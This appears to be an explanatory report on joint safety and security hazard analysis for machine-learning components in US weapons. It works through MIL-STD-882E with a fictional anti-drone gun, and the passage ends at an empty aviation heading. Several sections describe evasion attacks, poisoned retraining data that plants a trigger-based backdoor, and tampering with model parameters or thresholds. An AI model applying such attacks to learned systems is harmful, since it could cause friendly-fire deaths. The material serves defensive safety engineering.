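# Joint safety and security hazard analysis for machine learning in weapon systems

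## How US weapons are assessed for safety, and how learned software can be attacked

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for conditions in a machine that could kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment, and removes them or lowers the risk. US weapon programs practice it under the Department of Defense's military standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. Other people handle deliberate attacks on a weapon's computers, using a separate cybersecurity process with its own vocabulary and paperwork.

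Separating safety analysis from security analysis causes little trouble for a hydraulic pump, but it works badly for a learned component, meaning software whose behavior comes from training on data instead of written rules. A weapon's target recognizer, for example, can mistake a friendly helicopter for an enemy drone because the light is poor or because someone deliberately caused the error, and the crew is in the same danger either way. Joint safety and security analysis tries to study both causes together.

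### An invented example

The weapon described here is a fictional vehicle-mounted gun that defends troops against small drones. A camera and a radar scan the sky, and software combines their signals into tracks, each a running record of where one object is and how it moves. A learned recognizer labels each track, for example as a hostile drone, friendly aircraft or bird. When the label is "hostile drone", the mount turns the gun toward the object, and an operator has a few seconds to approve or refuse firing. The army periodically retrains the recognizer on images that units collect in the field.

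Five hazards matter:

- H1: the recognizer labels a friendly or crewed aircraft hostile.
- H2: the recognizer misses a hostile drone.
- H3: the gun moves while maintainers are near it.
- H4: poisoned retraining data plants a hidden failure in the recognizer.
- H5: false tracks flood the operator.

H4 is the only one of the five hazards that, as worded, presupposes an enemy. A strict analyst might also object that H4 should not be listed as a hazard because it is only a cause of H1 or H2. Whether that objection holds depends on how the standard separates a hazard from its causes.

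### From causal factor to mishap

The Department of Defense defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event". The standard defines a mishap as an unplanned event that unintentionally causes death, injury or occupational illness, or harms property or the environment. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard, which can then lead to a mishap.

In H3, the hazard is that a powered gun can swing through a space where people work, and the mishap is that the gun crushes a maintainer. Causal factors might include a stuck safety switch, a technician who skips a step, or a recognizer that labels a passing crow as hostile during an inspection. It usually takes several of these at once to cause a mishap. In its software guidance, the department expects mishaps in software-heavy systems to come from a combination of hardware, software and human errors.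 Because one hazard can have many causal factors, a program that removes one of them has not removed the hazard.

Under these definitions, a program could defend treating H4 as either a mechanism or a hazard. The strict analyst can reasonably argue that planted data is a mechanism and that the hazard is the recognizer's potential to mislabel. But "a real or potential condition" is broad enough to cover a recognizer that already carries a hidden failure. Keeping H4 as a separate entry has a practical benefit, because someone then has to be responsible for it.

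The work has eight elements, which programs normally complete in order and sometimes repeat. The program manager and the contractor first write down which requirements apply, who will formally accept risk, and how they will run the register of hazards. Next they identify the hazards by analyzing hardware, software, interfaces and intended use, with help from accident data on similar systems. They then assess the severity and probability of each potential mishap in every mode of the system. Maintenance counts as a mode, so they cannot drop H3 on the grounds that the gun is safe when nobody is servicing it.

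The fourth element is a list of possible mitigation measures with the risk reduction expected from each. The standard ranks designing a hazard out above guarding against it, and guarding against it above warning people about it. In the fifth element, the program selects measures and puts them in place. In the sixth, it checks through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that they are in place and work. Some risk usually remains, and in the seventh element an official with the right authority must accept it before anyone is exposed to it. If the remaining risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also concur. The eighth element continues throughout the weapon's life. If mishap reports or user feedback show that a hazard is worse than the engineers believed, the revised risk goes back for acceptance.

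If a contract calls for MIL-STD-882E but names no specific tasks, the contractor must follow only the standard's definitions and general requirements. The standard's more specialized analyses, including those for software functions and for systems made of other systems, are optional unless the contract names them.

### Severity, probability and risk level

In this vocabulary, risk combines how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is. Severity has four categories, and any one of the outcomes listed for a category is enough to place a mishap in it.

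| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | At least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
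| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness with no lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Probability has six levels, each described for both a single item and the whole fleet. The last column gives the numerical example from an appendix that programs need not follow. Any program that uses numbers must document its own definitions.

| Probability level | In the life of one item | Across the fleet | Example value |
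|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often | Continuous | 10⁻¹ or more |
| Probable (B) | Several times | Frequent | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ |
| Occasional (C) | Likely at some time | Several times | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, yet reasonably to be expected | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻³ |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it never happens | Unlikely but possible | Under 10⁻⁶ |
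| Eliminated (F) | Impossible | Impossible | None: the hazard is gone |

The example values are rates, calculated by dividing expected mishaps by a measure of exposure such as the life of one item, number of firings, hours of flight or miles driven. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative frequency data to judgment, and uses the verbal descriptions when no such data exist.

A matrix then turns each pair of grades into a risk level.

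| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

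In H3, a swinging gun can kill, so the severity is Catastrophic (1). If the engineers expect one such death for every 5,000 guns over their whole service lives, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per gun lifetime, which falls within Remote (D). The pair is 1D, so the risk level is Serious.

If a better safety switch made the accident a hundred times rarer, the rate would drop to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still Remote, and the risk level would still be Serious. A large improvement can leave the risk level unchanged because the Remote level spans a factor of a thousand, while the two levels above it span a factor of ten each. A switch that made the accident a thousand times rarer would bring the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is Improbable, and the risk level would fall to Medium. A Catastrophic hazard can go no lower than Medium in this matrix unless the designers remove it altogether. Under the standard, doctrine, training,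 warnings or protective equipment cannot bring a hazard to the Eliminated level.

Programs may use a different matrix if they derive it from this one and their service formally approves it. Further tables grade how much control software has over dangerous hardware and how thoroughly engineers must examine that software.

### What is in force

The standard dates from 1969, and the current text is still based on the 2012 edition. The Department of Defense amended it on 27 September 2023 with Change 1. Hales (2023) explained in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the purpose was to add considerations of civilian harm. The other changes Hales listed concern wording and references, and none alters the three tables above or addresses machine learning.

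A larger revision has been under way for years. The Air Force command that maintains the standard drafted a revision F in January 2021. Its cover letter, quoted in Green (2023), *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, called the existing guidance on machine learning and artificial intelligence "woefully lacking". According to the letter, software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and this assumption no longer held. The draft contained a scheme for grading AI functions, but parts of it were unfinished.

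That draft did not become the new standard. In February 2021 defense standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group, whose options included replacing MIL-STD-882E with a civilian standard. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, which it rejected in December 2022. One reason was its limited guidance on analyzing hardware, software and people together. The group's superiors then asked for a survey of gaps in MIL-STD-882E.

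By October 2024 the survey had found 62 gaps. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that number at an industry conference but did not list the gaps, so it is hard to know how many concern learned components. Under the plan they described, if the working group recommended keeping the standard and the department's standardization council agreed, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and leave the next batch of changes to a revision G. Their chart of member organizations includes safety and explosives offices, a human-factors group and the Pentagon's chief AI office, but no cybersecurity office.

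Revision F of MIL-STD-882 does not seem to have been published. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed Change 1 as active and most current in June 2026, and the acquisition reference site AcqNotes listed the same edition in August.

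The text in force has no guidance written for machine learning, but it does not exempt machine learning either. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and computer data, and the numbers inside a trained recognizer are computer data. The gun's recognizer is therefore software under MIL-STD-882E, and the general rules apply to it.

### How an attacker can make a learned component err

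An adversarial attack is a deliberate act that makes a learned component err. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens and what the attacker controls. For a weapon, the most important things an attacker might control are the inputs, the training data and the stored parameters.

In what NIST calls an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs a recognizer receives in use, without changing the recognizer itself, so that something that looks much the same to a person gets a different label. NIST's examples include stop signs that a model classified as speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Once the altered object leaves the scene, the recognizer works as before. In the invented gun, the result would be H1 or H2. NIST also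 describes attacks that interfere with a model's speed or energy use. When an operator has only seconds, a correct label that arrives late may be as bad as a wrong one.

Poisoned training data causes harm earlier and for longer, because the recognizer learns the error. NIST distinguishes several effects. The model may become worse at everything, which testers would probably notice. It may fail on a few cases that the attacker chose. Or it may contain a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker wanted. H4 is a backdoor hazard. A recognizer with a backdoor could easily pass an ordinary acceptance test, since the test images are unlikely to contain the pattern.

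Tampering with a model's parameters can have the same effects without any training. Parameters are the numbers that training produces, and a deployed system usually keeps them in a file. NIST notes that a supplier of model technology may do the tampering. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) points to cruder attacks, in which an intruder might replace the whole stored model or change only a setting, such as the threshold at which the system acts. Changing a setting takes little knowledge of machine learning and is close to an ordinary computer intrusion, which NIST leaves to existing cybersecurity classifications.

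Attackers may also try to extract secrets from a model. This does not by itself make the model err, but what they learn can help with a later attack. Defenses against all these attacks are uncertain. Modern cryptography often relies on formal proofs that hold under stated conditions, but NIST finds no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers adopt most defenses because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

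Each of the gun's hazards has a route of both kinds. The entries below are illustrations and do not come from any test.

| Hazard | A route with no attacker | A route with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| H1: friendly or crewed aircraft labeled hostile | A helicopter appears against the sun, at an angle rare in the training images | Tampered parameters turn one friendly type into "hostile" |
| H2: hostile drone missed | The drone is a new model that the training data lacks | The drone carries a pattern that the recognizer labels "bird" |
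| H3: gun moves near maintainers | A crow gets the label "hostile" while a safety switch is stuck | An intruder lowers the threshold for turning the gun |
| H4: hidden failure after retraining | Tired staff mislabel a batch of field images | An enemy slips chosen images into the batch |
| H5: false tracks flood the operator | Heavy rain clutters the radar | An enemy feeds false signals to the radar |

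Safety engineers routinely deal with the problems in the middle column. NIST's report excludes design flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures with no adversary present. At least one practitioner has presented both columns in one list. Green, a Navy civilian giving his own views and not the department's, showed a list of causal factors for AI systems by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. It includes biased data, mislabeled data and operator error, as well as hacking, deception and the insertion of false data. The list is on a conference slide with no official force, but it shows that the idea of an attack as a causal factor has reached people who do safety work.

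### Who does the work, and what they write down

The safety engineer identifies hazards and assesses mishap risk under MIL-STD-882E. In Green's account, the safety team also sets safety requirements, keeps the program manager informed, sits on the board that controls design changes, and approves closing hazards. Its central record is the hazard tracking system, which both the contractor and the government can access. The Department of Defense requires the system to record at least the hazards and their associated mishaps, the risk assessments, the mitigation measures considered and chosen, proof that those measures reduced the risk, the status of each hazard, and the formal risk acceptances.

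"Security tester" covers several jobs. The Department of Defense has cyber red teams, which are authorized to emulate an adversary's attack capabilities, according to a description of the governing instruction by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Testing weapons during acquisition is one of their three roles. Testers in developmental test and evaluation (DT&E), which takes place while a system is still being built, may do some of the same work, since the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods. A separate Department of Defense manual (2024) covers testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems at the later stage, when they face realistic operating conditions.

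Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, described how a team might examine a system with a learned component. The team should include specialists in attacks on machine learning and should be independent of the developers, so that reporting an unwelcome finding doesn't harm anyone's career. The team learns all it can about the system, finds the points where someone could influence the learned component, attacks there, and traces the effects through the rest of the system. It also checks ordinary performance, for instance by comparing the training data with data from the place of use. Its final report covers vulnerabilities, expected performance and its uncertainties, data leaks, the effect of these on the application, and possible remedies. A safety engineer could use much of this report. But the method is only a proposal, and it is meant to accompany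 a conventional cyber assessment of the whole system.

Security records for weapons more generally center on the mission. In a cyber table top, a discussion exercise resembling a war game, participants work through how an enemy might attack a system. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021) lists the results as potential vulnerabilities, demonstrated means of exploiting them, and the resulting effects on the mission. In September 2025 the department, by then also called the Department of War, announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its older Risk Management Framework, which it faulted for static checklists and manual work. The phases run from design through building, testing and deployment to operations, roughly the same part of a system's life cycle that MIL-STD-882E covers, but the announcement does not address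 mishaps or system safety.

Suppose a red team shows it can tamper with the gun's recognizer so that it labels one type of friendly helicopter "hostile". The team records the vulnerability, the demonstration and the effect on the mission. The safety engineer already has hazard H1 in the hazard tracking system, with a severity category and a probability level that may be based only on poor light and rare viewing angles. The system's minimum contents don't include fields for an attacker, the access an attack needs or a demonstrated exploit. Unless the program adds them, the H1 entry will reflect the red team's finding only if someone on one team thinks to tell the other.

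*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft program that would have defense personnel and contractors report both AI incidents and AI vulnerabilities through a single channel. The program has not been enacted. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system causes, or could foreseeably cause, unintended harm, and vulnerabilities would include any exploitable weakness that could create safety risks.

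## Whether harm caused by an attacker counts as a mishap

Even if the safety engineer hears about the red team's tampered recognizer, whether the finding belongs in the H1 entry depends on the definition of a mishap. If shooting down a friendly helicopter because of an enemy's trick is a mishap, the program has to grade it, track it and get an official to accept whatever risk remains. If it isn't, the safety engineer can leave it to the cybersecurity staff and still comply with MIL-STD-882E.

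### The argument from the definitions

The case for including attacks needs little beyond the standard's own vocabulary:

1. A hazard is any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap.
2. A recognizer that an enemy can deceive is in such a condition, since the deception could end with the gun firing on a friendly helicopter.
3. A causal factor is any mechanism that triggers a hazard, whether or not the mechanism is an accident.
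4. An attack on the recognizer is therefore a causal factor of H1, and an analysis of H1 that leaves it out is incomplete.

The first and third premises closely follow the text. The Department of Defense mentions neither chance nor error in its definition of a causal factor. It defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage, and does not mention motive. Engineers must also consider the operational environment when they look for hazards, and for an air-defense gun that environment includes an enemy.

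The second premise is the weak one because it assumes that the deaths are a mishap if an enemy deceives the recognizer and the gun fires on a helicopter. Few people would deny that this could happen. But the harm in a mishap has to be "unintentional", and an enemy who plants a pattern so that the gun will kill a helicopter crew intends the deaths.

Other wording also supports the objection. The definition of a hazard refers to an "unplanned event", but the enemy planned the attack. In the foreword, the department commits itself to protecting people from "accidental" death and property from "accidental" destruction. The foreword doesn't bind a contractor, but it is fair evidence of what the drafters intended.

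The definition of a mishap also includes negative environmental impacts from planned events. These events are presumably things like firing exercises, which the military itself schedules, so "planned" seems to mean planned by the people who run the system. If "unintentional" is also judged from their point of view, an enemy's plan to cause harm doesn't make the harm intentional. The objector could argue that planned events needed a special clause to be included and attacks have none, but on this reading attacks wouldn't need one.

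### Whose intention matters

The natural reply to the objection is that the gun's owner and operator did not want to kill the helicopter's crew, so the deaths were unintentional, whatever the enemy wanted. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig who apply methods from car safety to weapons, similarly take a mishap to be harm that a system's designers and operators do not intend. They say the standards make this clear and don't argue for it further.

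Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, offers better support. Its 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects that "human operators did not intend" to target. The failures that can lead to one include enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, alongside coding errors and human error. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the same list in the 2023 revision. So the department already has one policy that treats enemy action as a cause of failure and uses the operator's intent to decide whether an engagement was unintended.

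The directive supports counting harm caused by an attacker as a mishap, but only by analogy, because it uses its own term and does not define "mishap". According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the 2023 version also lists system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity as separate things that designers must provide. Someone could cite the same list to argue that attacks are the cybersecurity staff's responsibility.

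The reply also has to specify what the operator intends. In H1 the operator approves firing and means to destroy the object in the sky, but doesn't intend to kill a friendly crew. Intent to kill the crew has to be what counts, because otherwise ordinary friendly fire, with no attacker involved, would stop being a mishap.

A more serious difficulty is that using only the operator's viewpoint makes the definition far too broad. The gun's crew doesn't intend to die under enemy artillery either, so every combat death would count as a mishap, and the hazard tracking system would have to list everything an enemy might do. However, the paragraph on accepting risk in MIL-STD-882E refers to "system-related hazards", which suggests a second condition, that the harm must come from the system. A gun that fires on a helicopter meets that condition, but an artillery shell that lands on the gun does not.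 With both conditions, the reply seems sound, although the definition doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

### What the reporting rules do with enemy action

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), or DoDI 6055.07, governs which events the services must report and investigate. The department last amended it in 2019, and Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, listed it as active in May 2026. The procedure begins with a flowchart. If an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage, the next box reads, "Was the outcome of the event intended?" If the answer is yes, the event is not a mishap, but the question doesn't specify whose intention matters.

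Officials check the mishap against a list of 21 exemptions only in the second step. One exemption covers damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", and another covers vandalism, sabotage, terrorism and criminal acts. The order of the steps is weak evidence that an enemy's intention doesn't stop an event from counting as a mishap, since an event needs an exemption only if the first step didn't rule it out. The evidence is weak because the list also exempts intentional damage during authorized tests, which the flowchart would already have removed. The drafters may have included unnecessary exemptions to be thorough.

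The instruction's treatment of assault is better evidence that harm caused by an attacker can count as a mishap. It exempts injuries from attacks and assaults unless the victim was performing official duties, so an on-duty guard stabbed by an intruder seems to have suffered a reportable mishap, even though the intruder meant to do it. However, the instruction also has an exemption for criminal acts, which suggests the opposite, and it doesn't reconcile the two. Naval aviators once had a form called a "Direct Enemy Action Mishap Report", which is listed in the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3750.6R* (2009).

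The exemption for enemy action does not cover suspected friendly fire, which the Department of Defense defines to include mistaken killings by forces shooting at "what is thought to be a hostile force". This definition closely matches H1. Such an incident requires both a legal and a safety investigation, and a first notification within 48 hours that includes causal factors.

If the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter, safety investigators handle the case even if an enemy's pattern fooled the recognizer. If poisoned training data was the cause, the exemption for sabotage might apply, and it has no exception for friendly fire. The investigators would not be able to tell on the first day which cause was responsible.

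None of this should bind a safety engineer at the design stage. MIL-STD-882E takes precedence over DoDI 6055.07 where the two conflict, and its general requirements refer to the instruction only in requiring program offices to support investigations of serious mishaps. A reporting rule also has to limit how many events people investigate, so it can reasonably leave out some that a designer must consider. For example, the instruction exempts the routine replacement of worn parts, but designers must still account for wear.

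The reporting rule can still influence the design indirectly, because safety engineers look for hazards partly in records of past mishaps. Those records will tend to lack the events that the rule exempts the services from reporting, so attacks may have occurred even if none appear in the data.

### Civilian harm and the 2023 amendment

If the standard were only about accidents, its general purpose would give the objector a strong case. Change 1 weakened that case in 2023, following a plan for reducing civilian harm that the Secretary of Defense approved in August 2022. Hales reported that the plan called for the standard to bring three design features into safety reviews of future weapons: ways to render a weapon safe, to abort an attack after launch, and to adjust the yield.

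The amendment adds "mitigating risk of civilian harm" to the department's commitments in the foreword, and adds civilian-harm planners to the disciplines the foreword says should use the method. It defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities", along with other adverse effects on civilian life where practicable. It also adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements that a program must identify and write into its specifications.

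With Change 1, the department asked safety engineers to consider harm from deliberate action in combat, which is a stretch for a standard about accidents. If a commander approves a strike knowing that it will probably kill bystanders, their deaths are not accidental, but they fit the new definition of a mishap. An adjustable yield, likewise, is useful mainly when the weapon works as designed.

The amendment didn't make civilian harm a mishap, since the definition of a mishap is not among the changes Hales listed. Civilian harm is a source of requirements, but the process of grading and accepting risk still concerns mishaps. For the invented gun, the amendment helps with only part of H1, because the new definition of civilian harm covers a civilian airliner but not a military helicopter. For the airliner, it lets a program avoid the dispute over mishaps, because the definition contains no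 word like "unintentional" and doesn't depend on why the gun fired. The program could write a requirement to protect civilian aircraft that would apply equally to a coding error and to poisoned training data.

### Two proposals for redrawing the boundary

Braun and colleagues sort the risks of a defensive weapon into three categories. Their example is a missile system that protects government buildings or other infrastructure from air attack and is therefore placed among civilians.

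The first category is unintended harm that the system causes. A missile may launch without a command, or miss and hit the ground, and even a successful interception drops debris on the area below. The second is harm the system is meant to cause, such as destroying the incoming aircraft. Civilian safety rules, strictly applied, would require engineers to reduce this harm too, which would defeat the purpose of the weapon. The paper therefore leaves it to military decisions and the law governing conduct in war. The third is harm from the outside threat. Deploying the missiles reduces this risk, but may also make the site a target or escalate a conflict. The paper argues that decision-makers should weigh all three together, because without an outside threat there would be little reason to accept the other two. It acknowledges that the third is extremely hard to calculate.

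They classify attacks on the weapon itself less clearly. They say safety engineering must cover malicious action, both physical and digital, because the public expects developers to protect against it even though an attacker's risk can't be attributed to the system. Later they exclude cyber threats from the third category because air-defense missiles aren't meant to stop hackers. This leaves a hacked launch without an obvious category, since the first is for risks the system causes and they have already said that a cyber attack isn't one.

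Braun and colleagues distinguish the cause of a risk from its context, and this distinction could solve the problem. They allow that an attacker may be part of the context when designers can partly control the risk. The designers of the invented gun can influence how easily a pattern fools the recognizer, so the gun can be treated as the cause of the harm and the attacker as part of the context. H1 under attack then belongs in the first category, with the debris and the uncommanded launch. Braun and colleagues don't take this step. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the scheme on a real program.

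A more radical approach is to stop asking about intention. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) addresses a similar problem with cars. The main functional safety standard for road vehicles defines a hazard as a source of harm from malfunctioning behavior. Yet San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews, often because the cars had stopped to avoid a crash. No one could definitively link any of these incidents to an injury, but delaying a fire engine is still a safety problem.

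Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, propose treating safety as the satisfaction of a set of constraints, of which a limit on risk is only one. They also broaden "loss" to cover adverse outcomes generally, and state that "allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred." If this is applied to the gun, the enemy's intention is irrelevant to whether a loss occurred. But they were writing about road traffic, and they mention the relationship between safety and cybersecurity terms only as something still to consider. Their definition would also need an exception for weapons, because it counts injury or death to people as a loss, and a gun that works perfectly may injure or kill people. Braun and colleagues' second category would supply that exception.

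Koopman and Widen also give a reason to distrust the reply about the operator's intention. They oppose solving such problems by reinterpreting old definitions, because companies that mainly want to show compliance will pick the cheapest reading. A contractor short of money can read "unintentional" from the attacker's side, drop every attack from the hazard analysis, and cite the definition's literal wording. Until the department rewrites the definition, a program can at least record its own reading when it documents its safety approach at the start.

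### Four cases

The definitions give different answers when applied to particular events. The verdicts below are inferences, since none of the works discusses these cases.

| Event | Mishap if anyone's intention counts? | Mishap if only the owner's and operator's count, and the harm comes from the system? | DoDI 6055.07 | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: mud on the lens, friendly helicopter shot down | Yes | Yes | Reportable as friendly fire | First |
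| H1: an enemy agent sticks a pattern on the helicopter, with the same result | No | Yes | Reportable as friendly fire, unless the sabotage exemption applies | First, if the attacker is context |
| H2: drone missed, and its bomb kills the gun's crew | No | Disputed | Exempt as enemy action | Third |
| Enemy soldiers capture the gun and fire it at its owners | No | Depends on who counts as the operator | Exempt as enemy action | Third |

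Under Koopman and Widen's definition all four are losses.

The first two events are the best argument for judging intention from the operator's side. The wreckage and the recognizer's error are the same in both, and it may take months to tell mud from sabotage. A designer doesn't know in advance which will happen, and both may come from the same weakness, where changing a small part of the image flips the label. It makes little sense to count that weakness as a hazard when mud exposes it but leave it out of the analysis when an enemy does. The two causes still need separate lines under H1 because a lens wiper would remove the mud but not the pattern.

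H2 is harder to classify. The enemy's bomb kills the crew, so the gun wouldn't ordinarily be considered the source of the harm. But the standard defines a safety-critical function as one "whose failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result" in a severe mishap, so a failure to act can count. Whether missing a drone counts depends largely on how "directly" is read. If it does, then having too short a range seems to count too, and every shortfall in performance becomes a safety hazard. It seems more sensible to treat H2 primarily as a performance problem, whether an enemy deceived the recognizer or the drone was just an unfamiliar model.

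Safety engineers would still be unwise to ignore H2. The easiest way to make H1 rarer is to require more evidence before the recognizer labels anything hostile, but that will probably make it miss more drones. The department warns in the standard that measures optimized for one discipline may create hazards in another, so it asks the disciplines to coordinate.

When an enemy captures the gun, its owner and its operator are different people, though the reply treated them as one. Only the operator intends the deaths. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which taken literally includes an enemy soldier in the seat. The recognizer and the mount may also be working perfectly. This looks like a problem for anti-tamper design and physical security, and calling it a mishap would add little. But if the enemy takes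 control of the gun over a network while the crew is still at the controls, the gun moves or fires against the wishes of both its owner and its operator, as it would after a software fault, so the event belongs in the hazard analysis.

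## What the severity categories show and hide about an attack

Once a program accepts that an attack can cause a mishap, it has to grade the mishap's severity and likelihood. Severity is easier to grade. The Department of Defense defines it as the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences, without reference to cause. If the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter and kills the crew, H1 is Catastrophic (1), whether low sun or a tampered parameter file misled the recognizer.

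### Linking a security finding to a hazard

A security finding can take its severity from an existing hazard entry. The red team that tampered with the recognizer, for example, may not know how severe its finding is, because that depends on how fast the mount turns, what the operator sees and what the gun's rounds do to an aircraft. The safety engineer has already worked through those steps for H1. If the team links its finding to H1, the finding inherits category 1, and the program doesn't need a second severity scale. If a finding doesn't connect to any hazard, the program should determine whether the hazard list is missing an entry or the finding can't cause injury or damage.

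The tester has to use the right grade, though, because a hazard entry holds an initial assessment and later ones that account for safeguards. Suppose the designers add a limiter that slows the mount during maintenance, so that in H3 a maintainer would lose a hand instead of dying. Losing a hand is a permanent partial disability, so the severity drops to Critical (2). If the limiter is only a software setting that an intruder can change, an attack on it should get the initial grade of Catastrophic.

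Sometimes the finding corrects the hazard entry. An engineer who considers only rain clutter as a cause of H5 might expect the operator to get confused and hold fire, and so grade it Negligible (4). But an enemy who controls the false tracks can send them just as a helicopter passes, when a hurried operator is most likely to approve the wrong target. Severity depends on what a mishap "could result in", so H5 should have been graded Catastrophic from the start.

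### One death and fifty deaths

The Catastrophic category begins at one death or a loss of $10 million and has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one maintainer gets the same grade as one that kills fifty people in a transport helicopter. Oddly, the next category down, Critical, does take the number of people into account, since a mishap qualifies if it puts three people in hospital.

This can put hazards in the wrong order. With the better safety switch, H3 was still Serious at 2 × 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per gun lifetime. If the gun shot down a helicopter with fifty people aboard at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, that hazard would be Improbable (E) and its risk level Medium. Multiplying deaths by rate gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per gun lifetime for H3 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the helicopter hazard, which therefore has the lower risk level despite having more than twelve times the expected deaths.

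The highest severity category covers any possible death, regardless of how many people could die. This is fairly easy to defend for accidents, which hit whichever aircraft happens to be nearby. But an attacker can choose a target, and would probably prefer a full transport to a two-seat scout. Two attacks that take equal effort could differ in deaths by a factor of 25 and still fall in the same category, so the program would have no reason, based on severity category alone, to address the deadlier one first.

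### One attack on many guns

Every gun in the fleet runs a copy of the same recognizer, so a pattern or poisoned update that works on one gun will probably work on others. The standard gives a separate fleet description for each probability level, but not for each severity category. The fleet descriptions cover how often mishaps happen, and a program could meet them without considering how many might happen together.

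This example assumes a fleet of 200 guns and, for the sake of the arithmetic, a known chance of attack. In the first case, an ordinary fault gives each gun an independent 2 × 10⁻⁴ chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter during its service life. The expected number of such mishaps across the fleet is 0.04, and the chance of two or more is below one in a thousand.

The second case has no ordinary faults, but it has a 1 in 500 chance that an enemy triggers a backdoor that makes 20 guns each shoot down a helicopter on the same day. The fleet can again expect 0.04 mishaps, and the rate per gun is again 2 × 10⁻⁴. Both cases are 1D and therefore Serious. But with four people in each helicopter, if anything happens, the first case will most likely mean four deaths and the second will mean 80.

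Ordinary software faults also exist in every copy, but the same unusual conditions must usually arise at each gun to trigger them. An attacker may be able to create those conditions everywhere at once. Torens similarly warns in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards* that automated systems can easily grow to very large numbers, which makes very large incidents possible.

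In 2015 two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep's brakes and acceleration through its entertainment system. Their work led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, according to Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*.

Below the top category, the severity grade can depend on whether the engineer counts losses separately or together. Suppose an intruder makes guns swing back and forth until their drives fail, at a cost of $600,000 per gun. If the engineer scores each gun separately, the severity is Marginal (3). But the standard defines a mishap as "an event or series of events", so the engineer could treat 20 ruined guns as one mishap costing $12 million, which is Catastrophic. If the probability is Remote either way, counting the guns together raises the risk level from Medium to Serious. This seems more accurate when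 one attack caused all the damage, but the standard doesn't require it.

### Failed missions and stolen data

The severity table doesn't list mission failure or stolen secrets separately, and neither does the definition of monetary loss, which covers the costs of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, environmental cleanup and liabilities, injuries and illness, and any known fines.

Suppose false tracks put 50 guns out of action for two days without hurting anyone or breaking anything. The outcome is at most Negligible, and arguably not a mishap at all, even if it left an air base with no defense against drones. Stealing a copy of the recognizer's parameters isn't itself a mishap. If the thief could use them to design a pattern that causes H1, the program can grade the theft as a step toward H1. Otherwise the theft has no severity under the standard. Security testers, whose reports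 focus on the mission, may still rank both events among the most serious.

### How aviation grades attacks

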